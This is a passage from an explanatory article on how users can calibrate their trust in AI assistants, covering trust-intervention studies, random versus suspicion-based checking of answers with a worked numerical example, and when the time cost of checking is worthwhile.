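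Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final answer also reduced the combined error rates, but showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not. The AI was doing no extra thinking, so the message gave them no good reason to trust it more.

These are some of the best results for any remedy, though they come from groups of 20 or 30 people. The comparisons also focus on moments of high or low trust, and an explanation can change who reaches such a moment later in the session. Across all disagreements, the counter-arguments generally helped less.

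The method would be harder to use outside a laboratory. Participants reported their trust 30 times and always learned the right answer. When the researchers tried to infer trust from the record of each session, their best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with what people reported. High trust is also sometimes justified. The simulated AI was right 64% to 71% of the time, and the doctors were right 74% of the time without it, so a doctor who rated their trust in it at 9 out of 10 was overestimating it. But an assistant that is right 95% of the time would mostly create needless doubt if it argued against its own answers whenever trust reached 9.

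### Checking a random sample

Users can also improve the feedback they get by changing which answers they check. Most people would check the ones that look wrong, which helps them catch errors but doesn't reliably show how often the assistant makes them.

Suppose an assistant gives 200 answers and 30 are wrong, so it is right 85% of the time. Forty answers look suspicious, and 12 of those are wrong. The other 160 look fine, but 18 of those are wrong. The user has time to check 40 answers.

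| Answers checked | Errors found | Accuracy the user would infer |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 suspicious ones, ignoring the rest | 12 | 70% |
| The 40 suspicious ones, assuming the rest are right | 12 | 94% |
| 40 at random | 6 on average | 85% on average |

Checking only suspicious answers for another year would not correct either of the first two figures. A random sample doesn't have this bias, though it can still be off by chance, usually by less than 10 points with 40 checks, and this error shrinks with more checks. About 32 of the 40 random checks would fall on answers that looked fine, so the user would also learn that roughly one in nine of those is wrong, which someone who checks only suspicious answers never finds out.

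Random checking catches half as many errors here, so it is a bad way to protect any particular decision. A sensible compromise is to check 20 suspicious answers and 20 chosen at random from the rest, and to count the errors in each group separately. On average, the user would find errors in 30% of the suspicious answers and 11% of the others. These two rates are a better guide to which answers to doubt than a single accuracy figure of 85%.

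The user has to choose the random answers by a rule fixed in advance, such as every tenth one, or they will start picking answers they already doubt again. They also need an outside source to check the answers against. Someone who asked ten questions a day and checked one at random would need about six weeks to reach 40 checks. Colleagues can collect checks faster by pooling results. If 20 people who use the same assistant for similar work each check ten random answers, they can estimate an accuracy of 85% to within about five percentage points.

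### When people use an assistant to avoid checking

One objection is that people use assistants to save themselves work. They rarely open the sources an assistant cites, and in the jar task many ignored good advice that required a little arithmetic.

The objection is strong against remedies that add work to every answer. Suppose a question takes ten minutes to research by hand, one minute with an assistant, and five more minutes to check. Checking every answer cuts the saving from nine minutes to four. Checking one in ten leaves an average saving of eight and a half minutes, so the objection doesn't rule out occasional random checks. It also doesn't rule out wording that reflects real differences in confidence, or performance figures for each type of question, since someone else has done the checking for those figures. A ten-second pause on a few answers might be tolerable. A disclaimer takes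 almost no time to read, but people may soon stop noticing it. Compulsory reflection and hidden answers probably won't last in a product that people are free to stop using, though a hospital could require them for drug doses.

Skipping a check can also be the right decision. If a mistake would waste 30 minutes and a five-minute check would reveal it, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above one in six. In the example of 200 answers, the user should check the suspicious ones, which have a 30% error rate, and skip the others, which have an 11% error rate. If a mistake would waste three hours, the threshold falls below 3% and both kinds need checking. To avoid unnecessary checks, users therefore need a fair idea of those error rates, which they can get with little effort by checking a few answers at random.
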